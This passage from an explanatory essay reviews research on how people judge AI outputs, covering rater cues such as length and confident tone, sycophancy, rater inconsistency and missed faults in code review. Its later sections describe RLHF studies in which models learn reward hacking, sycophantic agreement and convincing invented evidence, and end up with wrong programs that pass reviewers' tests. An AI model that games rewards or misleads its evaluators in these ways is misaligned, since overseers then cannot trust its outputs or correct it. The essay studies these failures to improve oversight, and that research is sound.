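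More data per person may not help much either. Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up that contacted 530 PRISM participants two years later and found only marginal gains from training models on individual preferences. A company that wants to know whether a particular reviewer likes short answers would probably do better to ask about length directly than to ask about "helpfulness" or infer the preference from a few dozen ratings.

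### Confident answers and undetected errors

Finding out whether raters are wrong to reward a feature requires checking the answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this for tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts asked for a cautious or authoritative tone, some for simple or complex language, and some for neither. Crowdworkers, told to use Google or Wikipedia, marked factual errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers checked 300 themselves as an estimate of the truth. The table leaves out refusals.

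| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative tone | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers found, especially in authoritative answers. The researchers found errors about twice as often in authoritative answers as in cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported errors less than a third as often in authoritative answers as in cautious ones. If both differences are real, people took confidence as a sign of accuracy when it was a sign of error, much as they misread good proportions in AI-made faces.

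The evidence for the crowdworkers' half of the finding is stronger than the evidence for the researchers' half. The researchers rated 300 answers spread over five conditions, or about 60 each, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% comes from roughly 20 errors and could be chance. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers expected a particular result, and they acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

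In an earlier experiment in the same paper, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 answers and another group rated the answers' overall quality. Refusing a request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. So people may give little weight even to errors that others notice. Crowdworkers also showed a halo effect, in which a general impression affects more specific judgments. They reported more factual errors when an answer belonged to a different question, although the mismatch doesn't make its facts less true.

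In the study of tone, crowdworkers' ratings of an answer's quality had a correlation of .68 with how assertive it seemed. Hosking and colleagues note that the correlation does not show which causes which, since good answers may also sound more assertive. Newer preference datasets suggest the effect depends on the setting. Movva and colleagues found that uncertain or deflecting answers lost 14 points in HH-RLHF and that definitive answers gained 8 points on Reddit. In PRISM, where many conversations were about values or controversial topics, definitive opinions lost 8 points.

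### Longer explanations, higher confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested length and stated certainty separately. They asked 301 people to read AI answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimate the probability that each was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old models. The researchers chose questions of varied difficulty, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

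In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations the models normally gave. Their estimates separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUC of .59 or .60, where .50 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, had an AUC of .75 to .78. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these AUCs correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for the people and 1 for the models. By comparison, people judging lies averaged a d′ of 0.24.

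In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths with three levels of certainty. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest contained only the statement of certainty. Each question appeared in all nine versions across participants, so neither length nor certainty had any validity as a cue to correctness. People were still more confident in answers with longer explanations and in those that began with "I am sure". Long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC was .54 with long explanations and .57 with none).

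This shows that length can increase confidence without adding useful evidence. Because the researchers deliberately removed length's validity as a cue, the result doesn't show that length is worthless in ordinary answers. They also made certainty a valid cue by selecting only the cases in which a model's wording matched its internal probability. People already used this cue, so they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones without having learned anything.

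Even then, people did not choose better answers, because most lacked the knowledge to do so. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. We can't tell whether the normal explanations contained valid signs that people missed, because Steyvers and colleagues did not code other features of the text, and a model's internal probability may not show in what it writes.

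### Agreement with the user

AI models often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. Raters may contribute to it by rewarding agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer answers that GPT-4 judged more truthful.

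Sharma and colleagues then ran an experiment with a clearer criterion. They showed crowdworkers two answers to each of 266 misconceptions. One corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and the other agreed with it as convincingly as possible. Most people preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so those who chose the wrong answer were probably persuaded by a good argument rather than flattered. The test was unusually hard, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. The result shows that people can mistake a persuasive falsehood for the truth, which is a different problem from liking answers that agree with them.

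If a user says something true, the answer should normally agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated answers by whether the user's claim was true. A language model graded how agreeable each answer was and whether the claim was true, and its judgments matched those of human experts about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

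| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Contested moral claim | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Invalid moral claim | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters slightly preferred answers that agreed with the user overall, but in most comparisons in Community Alignment and about half of those in Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name), the two answers agreed equally. In HH-RLHF, people rewarded agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, so the preference that Sharma and colleagues found there may have been partly sensible. Chatbot Arena users, by contrast, rewarded agreement most when their moral claims were invalid.

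One reason may be that Chatbot Arena users voted on replies to their own messages to compare models. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers were paid to choose as if they had written the requests, and for Community Alignment, people from several countries considered answers that expressed different values. But the datasets also contain different requests and models, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues can't isolate the cause. The label "invalid" is also hard to defend for some moral claims, which brings back the problem of disputed criteria.

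The validity of agreement with the user as a cue depends mainly on how often users are right. Someone who checks answers for well-informed colleagues may do well to trust agreement, but it would mislead them when checking answers for people with false beliefs about medicine. Users may find it hard to notice the problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

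### Cues with both halves measured

Nobody appears to have published the full lens equation for people rating AI answers. The closest work is by Laubrock, who calculated it for language models as judges. In one task, the models had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. Fifteen cues together predicted the truth fairly well (R_e = .56), but how closely the models' use of the cues matched the cues' actual validity (G) ranged from .15 to .83. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, all the models he analysed treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although this cue had almost no validity (.03). They ignored first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue (−.33). A study of human raters could find similar mismatches, though people may use such cues differently.

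PRISM already has the ratings, and Chen and colleagues have coded the cues. If experts checked the accuracy of a random sample of PRISM's factual answers, researchers could also estimate each cue's validity, or how well it predicts accuracy. The table shows what these studies measured for each cue. An empty cell means the study did not measure validity. The figures are on different scales, so they don't show which cue matters most.

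| Cue | Measured utilisation | Measured validity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 5.56 rating points per standard deviation | | Chen and colleagues |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 rating points per standard deviation | | Chen and colleagues |
| Headings, lists and bold type | 19-point higher win rate on LMArena | | Movva and colleagues |
| Refusal language | −2.14 rating points per standard deviation | | Chen and colleagues |
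| Longer explanation | Higher confidence that the answer is correct | None, by design | Steyvers and colleagues |
| "I am sure" rather than "I am not sure" | Higher confidence that the answer is correct | None, by design | Steyvers and colleagues |
| Authoritative rather than cautious tone | Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 2.2% rather than 7.1% | Researchers found errors in 24.6% rather than 12.5% | Hosking and colleagues |
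| Complex rather than simple language | Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.4% rather than 5.1% | Researchers found errors in 18.6% rather than 25.0% | Hosking and colleagues |
| Agreement with the user | Preferred answer more often the more agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 points | | Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
| "Human" rather than "AI" label | People chose the same passages 13.7 points more often | | Haverals and Martin |

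## Inconsistent ratings and evidence the overseer never sees

Cue weights like these are averages over many answers. A rater may weigh a feature heavily in one answer and lightly in the next, which lowers consistency (R_s). A rater may also fail to notice the feature. Both problems produce verdicts that look careless, and someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell which problem caused them.

The personality psychologist David Funder separated these problems in 1995, in a model of how people judge each other's character. For a judgment to be accurate, the other person must do something relevant to the trait, and the judge must be in a position to observe it, detect it, and use it correctly. The lens model merges detection and use, because a cue the judge never noticed and one the judge noticed but dismissed both get a weight of zero.

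In Funder's model, the steps multiply, so one weak step limits the whole judgment. Suppose an AI agent sometimes deletes a file it should have kept, and its log records the deletion in 90% of those cases. The reviewer reads the relevant part of the log 40% of the time and, when they do, recognises the deletion as a mistake 80% of the time. They therefore catch 29% of these deletions (.90 × .40 × .80). Training that made recognition perfect would raise this to 36%, while reading every log in full would raise it to 72%.

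### How often raters agree

Raters agree most when the question is specific. For *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, human raters marked AI-made work from 50 tasks against explicit pass/fail criteria. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, experts ranked whole pieces of work against each other and agreed only 71% of the time. Haste is an unlikely explanation, because each comparison took over an hour on average.

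Percentage agreement should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Two reviewers who each approve a random 95% of outputs will agree on 90.5% of them. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this and is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance. In *MKA*, chance agreement was 57.6% and kappa was .996.

Clinicians agreed much less in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), where they rated advice that a chatbot or a clinician had written from patients' glucose monitor data. The reliability of a single clinician's rating, where 1 is perfect agreement, was .27 for overall quality, .32 for empathy and .09 for clinical accuracy. Reliability also falls when the answers differ little, so if nearly all of them were accurate, the .09 would not show that clinicians fail to recognise serious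 errors.

Two people can disagree because each consistently applies a different rule, so to measure inconsistency within one person, researchers have to repeat the same case. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of a different kind of judgment. Over three to five sessions, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the order of the details shuffled. On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

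Keswani and colleagues also fitted separate weights for each session. Some people relied more and more on the detail that mattered most to them, while others kept changing how much each detail counted. A single set of weights fitted to all sessions would make both groups look inconsistent, although the first group may just have been working out what they thought.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines pairs of near-identical items in existing datasets where the same person rated both. In PRISM, where people rate AI answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 for 19.9% of pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 35.7%. But this figure overstates inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs of requests differed enough in meaning that one deserved a higher rating. On the three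 equivalent pairs, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

Asking raters to explain themselves may not expose the problem. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. Some who had reported no swaps at the time described the trick afterwards, so people may notice a swap without reporting it. Either way, a fluent justification is weak evidence that the rater would make the same choice again.

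### Noise and missed cues

Inconsistency limits achievement (r_a) in a way that we can calculate. Suppose a rating is the sum of a steady part, which would be the same on every occasion, and random noise unrelated to the truth. If the reviewer rates the same outputs twice, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is their reliability, ρ, which is the steady part's share of the variance. The noise then shrinks the correlation with the truth by a factor of √ρ:

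r_a = (correlation of the steady part with the truth) × √ρ

The correlation in brackets cannot exceed 1, so achievement cannot exceed √ρ. With a reliability of .64, even a reviewer whose steady judgment was perfect would have an r_a of only .80.

The average achievement of a group's members similarly cannot exceed the square root of the average correlation between their ratings. If we treat the clinicians' reliabilities as average correlations, the limit is about .52 for overall quality and .30 for clinical accuracy. The true limits may be somewhat higher, because differences in leniency lower this kind of reliability without lowering correlations. One clinician could also be much more accurate than the average.

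Repeated ratings also help to interpret a low R_s. The invented reviewer from the lens equation example had an R_s of .80, so the coded cues explained 64% of the variation in the reviewer's ratings. If the reviewer rated the same outputs twice and the two sets of ratings correlated at .80, another 16% of the variation would come from consistent responses to something the analyst had missed, and the remaining 20% would be noise.

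Chen and colleagues nearly missed such a cue in PRISM. They had planned to measure fluency by reading ease, but before looking at any ratings, they inspected the answers and found that a length cap had cut off 12.9% of them mid-sentence. They made coherence the main measure instead and found that raters rewarded it. Under the original plan, they could have mistaken raters' sensible dislike of unfinished answers for noise.

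A similar explanation may apply to the most striking case that Ghafouri and colleagues report, in which one PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers class this as a non-attitude, a response from someone with no real opinion on the question. They put 25 of 44 identical exchanges in this category, though they had selected all 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points. However, PRISM participants scored up to four answers side by side. A participant might consistently give a plain greeting a lower score when a warmer one appears next to it, and an analyst who ignored the other answers would mistake this for noise.

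Pooling different people has the same effect. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) fitted one scoring rule to human evaluators and a separate one to each of two language models, then measured the error that no such rule could remove. That error was 1.25 for the human evaluators, 1.14 for Llama 3.1 70b and 0.32 for GPT-4o. The human figure includes real differences in taste between people as well as each person's inconsistency. Differences between raters can't explain Llama's error, since a single model made all of its judgments.

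Inconsistent ratings do more harm when they lean in one direction, because the errors are then less likely to cancel out across raters. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the others did. This difference could partly be an artifact of the scale, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to vary. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

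### Valid signs that go unnoticed

Experts also miss valid evidence, even when it is on the page. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Pairs of human reviewers overlapped on only 3.4% of their criticisms, compared with 20.9% for pairs of AI reviewers. Of the criticisms made only by AI reviewers, 81.8% were correct. Some human reviewers may have noticed these faults and thought them too minor to mention, but the low overlap suggests that each person finds only a small part of a paper's faults.

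Time limits should make this worse, because a reviewer who runs out of time never reaches some of the evidence. Wen and colleagues' reviewers, who had ten minutes per program, are consistent with this explanation, but the study used only one time limit, so we can't tell how much more they would have found in twenty minutes.

The layout of an output can also hide a fault. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this with reasoning traces, the visible steps that lead to a model's answer. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and planted one error in some of the traces. Fifty people then looked for errors, and reporting one in a correct trace counted as a false alarm.

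| Format of the reasoning | Planted errors located | False alarms | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A reusable template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

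People located nearly all the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning but little more than half of those in the format they liked best, a plan followed by its execution. Both formats contained a planted error, so the layout seems to have affected whether people found it. Lim and colleagues also emphasise that the preferred formats produced more false alarms, but the evidence for this is weak because each person judged only one trace per format in this task. The false alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% probably represent two and five people.

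The formats also differed in length and wording, so structure may not be the cause. For the factual questions, only two formats (the smaller problems and the template) contained planted errors, so those two are harder to compare with the rest. Participants saw the same problem in all six formats and could have used a correct trace to spot an error in another. An overseer normally gets one trace and does not know whether it contains an error.

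Work that looks finished may discourage people from checking it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its model Claude, of which 1,209 produced an output such as a document, an app or a piece of code. In those conversations, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context than in the others. But they also gave more instructions, so they were not simply less engaged. Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished when it looks that way, but it did not measure how finished the work looked. Users may also have checked the work outside the conversation, for example by running the code, and accuracy may matter less when the task is to design a web page.

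A lens analysis can easily misdiagnose errors that occur because the overseer never saw some of the evidence. For example, a reviewer may never open an agent's log that contains a warning. If the analyst codes the warning as a cue, matching (G) falls, as it does when a reviewer ignores a fact-checker, and the reviewer seems to trust the wrong cues. If the analyst doesn't code it, predictability (R_e) is low and the task seems to offer only weak cues. A reviewer who opens only some logs reacts to the warning only some of the time, which lowers R_s and looks like noise.

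A researcher can test whether a reviewer missed a warning in an output by recording which parts the reviewer opens, or by pointing to the warning without explaining it. If pointing it out changes the verdict, the reviewer had probably missed it. If not, the reviewer either doesn't understand the warning or doesn't think it matters.

### Code review when the volume triples

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. Output per active developer roughly doubled within ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice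 as many to handle. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at around 50%, but the typical reviewer gave about twice as many of these approvals as before, while still commenting on only about three pull requests a month.

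In Funder's terms, nearly a third of the changes never reached a human judge, so training reviewers in what to look for would not have helped with those. The silent approvals are harder to interpret, because a reviewer may read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and leave no comment. Reviewers evidently did not approve all AI code without scrutiny, since pull requests labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging.

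The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier change, declined slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not show that reviewers caught the errors. A revert happens only after someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. As He and colleagues acknowledge, reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The share also fell even though developers' reverts grew to about 1.4 times their earlier level, because their total output grew to 1.8 times.

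Even a complete record of faults in the merged code would not be enough to measure the reviewers' accuracy. Suppose 10% of proposed changes used to be faulty and reviewers accepted 40% of the faulty ones. If AI reduced the share of faulty changes to 5% and overloaded reviewers began accepting 80% of them, the faulty changes that got through would still equal 4% of all proposals. Automated reviewers could also keep that share steady by catching faults that people missed. To measure the reviewers' accuracy, a company would need to know how many faulty changes they saw and how many of those they accepted, for instance by having experts re-examine a random sample of both approved and rejected changes.

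### Why rare faults are easy to miss

If AI-written code does contain fewer faults, reviewers may miss a larger share of those that remain. The best evidence comes from visual search. In 2005, the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a tool among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

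Later experiments by Wolfe and Van Wert suggested that rarity changes how readily people call something a target and how long they keep looking, but has little effect on their sensitivity. A change in readiness biases how people use evidence, while stopping too early means they fail to detect it. Someone who stops reading a log halfway will miss a fault near the end, however little evidence they would need to report it.

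Langer, Baum and Schlicker have proposed analysing human oversight of AI with signal detection theory, treating the faulty output as the signal. Under this theory, it can be sensible for an overseer to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. The table describes an overseer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who sets the threshold to maximise correct verdicts. This threshold is c = ln(share wrong ÷ share correct) ÷ d′, where a negative c means leaning towards acceptance.

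| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best threshold (c) | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | −1.10 | 54% | 2% |
| 1% | −2.30 | 90% | under 0.1% |

The overseer is equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones in every row, but accepts most of the wrong ones once they become rare. The total number of wrong outputs accepted still falls, from 54 when 100 out of 1,000 outputs are wrong to 9 when 10 are wrong.

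These thresholds are best only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If a miss does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary rejection and 10% of outputs are wrong, the best threshold returns to 0, and an overseer who uses it will accept only 16% of the wrong outputs. An overseer whose employer counts only correct decisions has no reason to be that strict.

Applying this finding to AI oversight is an inference, because Wolfe's participants knew what a tool looked like, while an overseer may not know what form a fault will take. Still, the finding suggests caution about experiments in which errors are common. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that the AI often got wrong, and Lim and colleagues' participants were searching for planted errors. People who regularly find errors in a short experiment may find a smaller share of them in a job where almost all the AI's outputs are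 correct.

A strict threshold is also hard to maintain when faults are rare. If 1% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, an overseer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 will catch about 8 of the 10 faults, but will also reject about 157 correct outputs. About 95% of the rejections would be mistaken, and the people whose work was rejected would probably press for more lenient reviews.

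## What happens when an AI is trained on the overseer's approval

Most studies of oversight hold the AI's outputs fixed and measure how well people judge them. In RLHF, people's ratings also change the outputs. Suppose raters like polished prose, and polished answers are usually correct. Training on their ratings makes all the answers more polished, including the wrong ones, so polish becomes a weaker sign of correctness. The raters then rate wrong answers more highly, even though they judge the same way as before.

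### The reward model as a copy of the rater

Fitting a reward model is a kind of policy capturing, because it estimates how much each feature of an answer counts with the raters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the usual method. It gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends on the difference between their scores:

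P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%, and if A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. A reward model is usually a neural network that takes the whole answer as input, so it can use cues that no researcher thought to code.

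If raters sometimes choose at random, the reward model's scores move closer together, but their order need not change. If raters consistently prefer longer answers or agreement with the user, the scores fully reflect that preference. The reward model therefore loses much of the raters' inconsistency but keeps their mistaken weights. Older lens studies found that a formula fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. But in those studies nobody altered the cases to raise the formula's scores, whereas RLHF trains the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher.

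### Substance and polish

Suppose every answer has some amount of substance, a, and some amount of polish, b. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. The criterion is substance alone. An overseer who can see both gives each answer the score

S = 0.6a + 0.8b

The covariance between the score and substance is 0.6 + 0.8ρ. The variance of the score is 0.36 + 0.64 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × ρ, or 1 + 0.96ρ. Achievement is therefore

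r_a = (0.6 + 0.8ρ) ÷ √(1 + 0.96ρ)

In the table, an answer counts as correct if its substance is above average, and the overseer approves it if its score is above average. The last column also assumes that both features are normally distributed.

| Correlation between substance and polish (ρ) | Achievement (r_a) | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| .7 | .90 | 85% |
| 0 | .60 | 70% |
| −.3 | .43 | 64% |

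The overseer gives polish the same weight in every row. R_e is 1 because one of the cues is the criterion itself, and R_s is 1 because the formula reproduces the overseer's scores exactly. Achievement therefore equals matching (G), and the loss in achievement is entirely a loss in matching. The same weights gave an achievement of .90 when polish and substance were positively correlated, so an analyst who saw only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that this overseer had always judged poorly.

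Training can also raise polish without changing the correlation. Starting from the top row, suppose every answer becomes one standard deviation more polished. Every score rises by 0.8, so r_a stays at .90 and G does not change. But if the overseer keeps the old threshold, the share of wrong answers that pass rises from 15% to 48%, as if the overseer had become more lenient. Raters who compare two answers would avoid this problem because the extra polish is equal in both and cancels out.

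### Why the correlation falls

RLHF normally limits how far a model can move from its starting point. Shapira and colleagues analyse the ideal result of training under this limit. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A feature becomes more common if the original model's answers with that feature have larger multipliers on average. When β is small, the change in a feature's average is about β times its covariance with the reward. In the example with ρ at .7, that covariance is 1.16 for substance and 1.22 for polish, so training at first improves both almost equally.

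This kind of training can only make answers the model could already produce more or less likely. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in half its answers, and training multiplies the probability of agreeing answers by twice as much as that of the others. Agreement rises to 67%. If the model originally agreed only 2% of the time, the same reward raises agreement to just 4%. Likewise, training can make correct answers more frequent if the model sometimes finds them, but if it almost never does, training can improve little besides polish. Wrong answers then catch up with right ones in polish, and ρ falls.

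Selecting high-scoring answers also lowers ρ, the correlation between substance and polish. Suppose ρ starts at .7 and a developer keeps only the tenth of answers that our overseer scores highest. Among the answers kept, ρ is about zero, because an answer with less substance needed more polish to score high enough. The overseer's achievement on these answers is about .64. But their average substance is 1.57 standard deviations above the original average, close to the 1.75 that a perfect judge's selection would reach. So a drop in achievement after training doesn't prove that the outputs got worse.

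This general problem is called Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Goodhart noticed statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and that Strathern turned this into the better-known rule that a measure can't be trusted once it becomes a target. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four variants that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished. In the regressional variant, choosing the highest scores also selects for errors in the measure, as happened with the top tenth of answers. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails at the extremes. In the causal variant, the measure is only a sign of the goal, so raising it directly does nothing for the goal, as when a model adds polish to a wrong answer. In the adversarial variant, an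 agent exploits the measure for its own ends.

The damage optimisation does depends partly on how common extreme values are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises theoretical work showing that very strong optimisation remains useful if extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the measure's error. As extreme errors become more common, the correlation between measure and goal falls to zero and can then turn negative, at which point further optimisation does harm.

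Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed a similar turning point in 2023. In their experiments, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes, the score from a reward model kept rising with more optimisation, while the score on the "true objective", a second reward model standing in for human raters, peaked and then declined. The experiments show that optimising for a copy's score can eventually lower the original's, but they don't show how real people would have judged the outputs.

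*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. Reward hacking occurs when a measure correlates with the true goal under some starting policy, but optimising the measure serves the true goal worse than that policy did. In one example, a traffic simulation with a few automated cars, average speed is a sensible measure of short commutes when people drive normally, but the correlation breaks down when the automated cars learn to maximise speed. By this definition, keeping the top tenth of answers was not reward hacking, because substance improved.

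### More approval without more correct answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes outputs harder for people to judge. Besides the ten programming reviewers, they hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These raters were given a question about a long passage and two possible answers, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage and read a model's argument for the answer it had chosen. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too many for most people to read in that time.

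The researchers trained the question-answering model, a version of Llama 2, against two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments in the same task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests. Raters then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. To keep the comparison fair, the false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

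| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | False positives | All wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed in any of the three settings, so we can estimate where the extra approvals went. Approving one more wrong output adds an error, and approving one more correct output removes one. For programs, approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. By the same arithmetic, about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approvals went to wrong answers with the Chatbot Arena reward model. With the task-specific reward model, people approved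 more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Greater leniency alone would have raised approval of correct outputs too, so these reviewers had become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

The study also offers a rare estimate of achievement in AI oversight. The programming reviewers' verdicts correlated with correctness at .49, a little below the average in older lens studies. They correlated more strongly, at .59, with whether a program passed the two simplest tests, and two reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other at .63. The reward, which was based on those two tests, therefore approximated the reviewers' verdicts fairly well, and training optimised a cue that they relied on heavily. Wen and colleagues did not code other cues or estimate G.

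The study's examples suggest how the cues lost validity. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, some passed all of a reviewer's three to five tests but failed on other inputs. Wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic after training, which made them harder to read and left reviewers more dependent on their tests. In the reading task, the original model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of the made-up statistics supporting it.

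Careless reviewing is unlikely to explain the errors. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten reviewers made more errors after the model was trained, as did 71% and 76% of the raters in the two question-answering settings. When the researchers trained models on correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem.

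### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and found serious faults in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for the reading task were given the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could not check an answer against the text, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right.

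The model in training also lacked most of the story, because the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified about 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. This is an extreme case of training in which only polish can improve, since a model that cannot find the right answer can still learn to write a better argument for a guess.

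They then corrected the setup by giving both the reward model and the model in training the full story, switching to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. (An appendix to their post gives the rise as 36% to 70%, with an early dip while the model learned the answer format.) This time, the reward rose along with accuracy.

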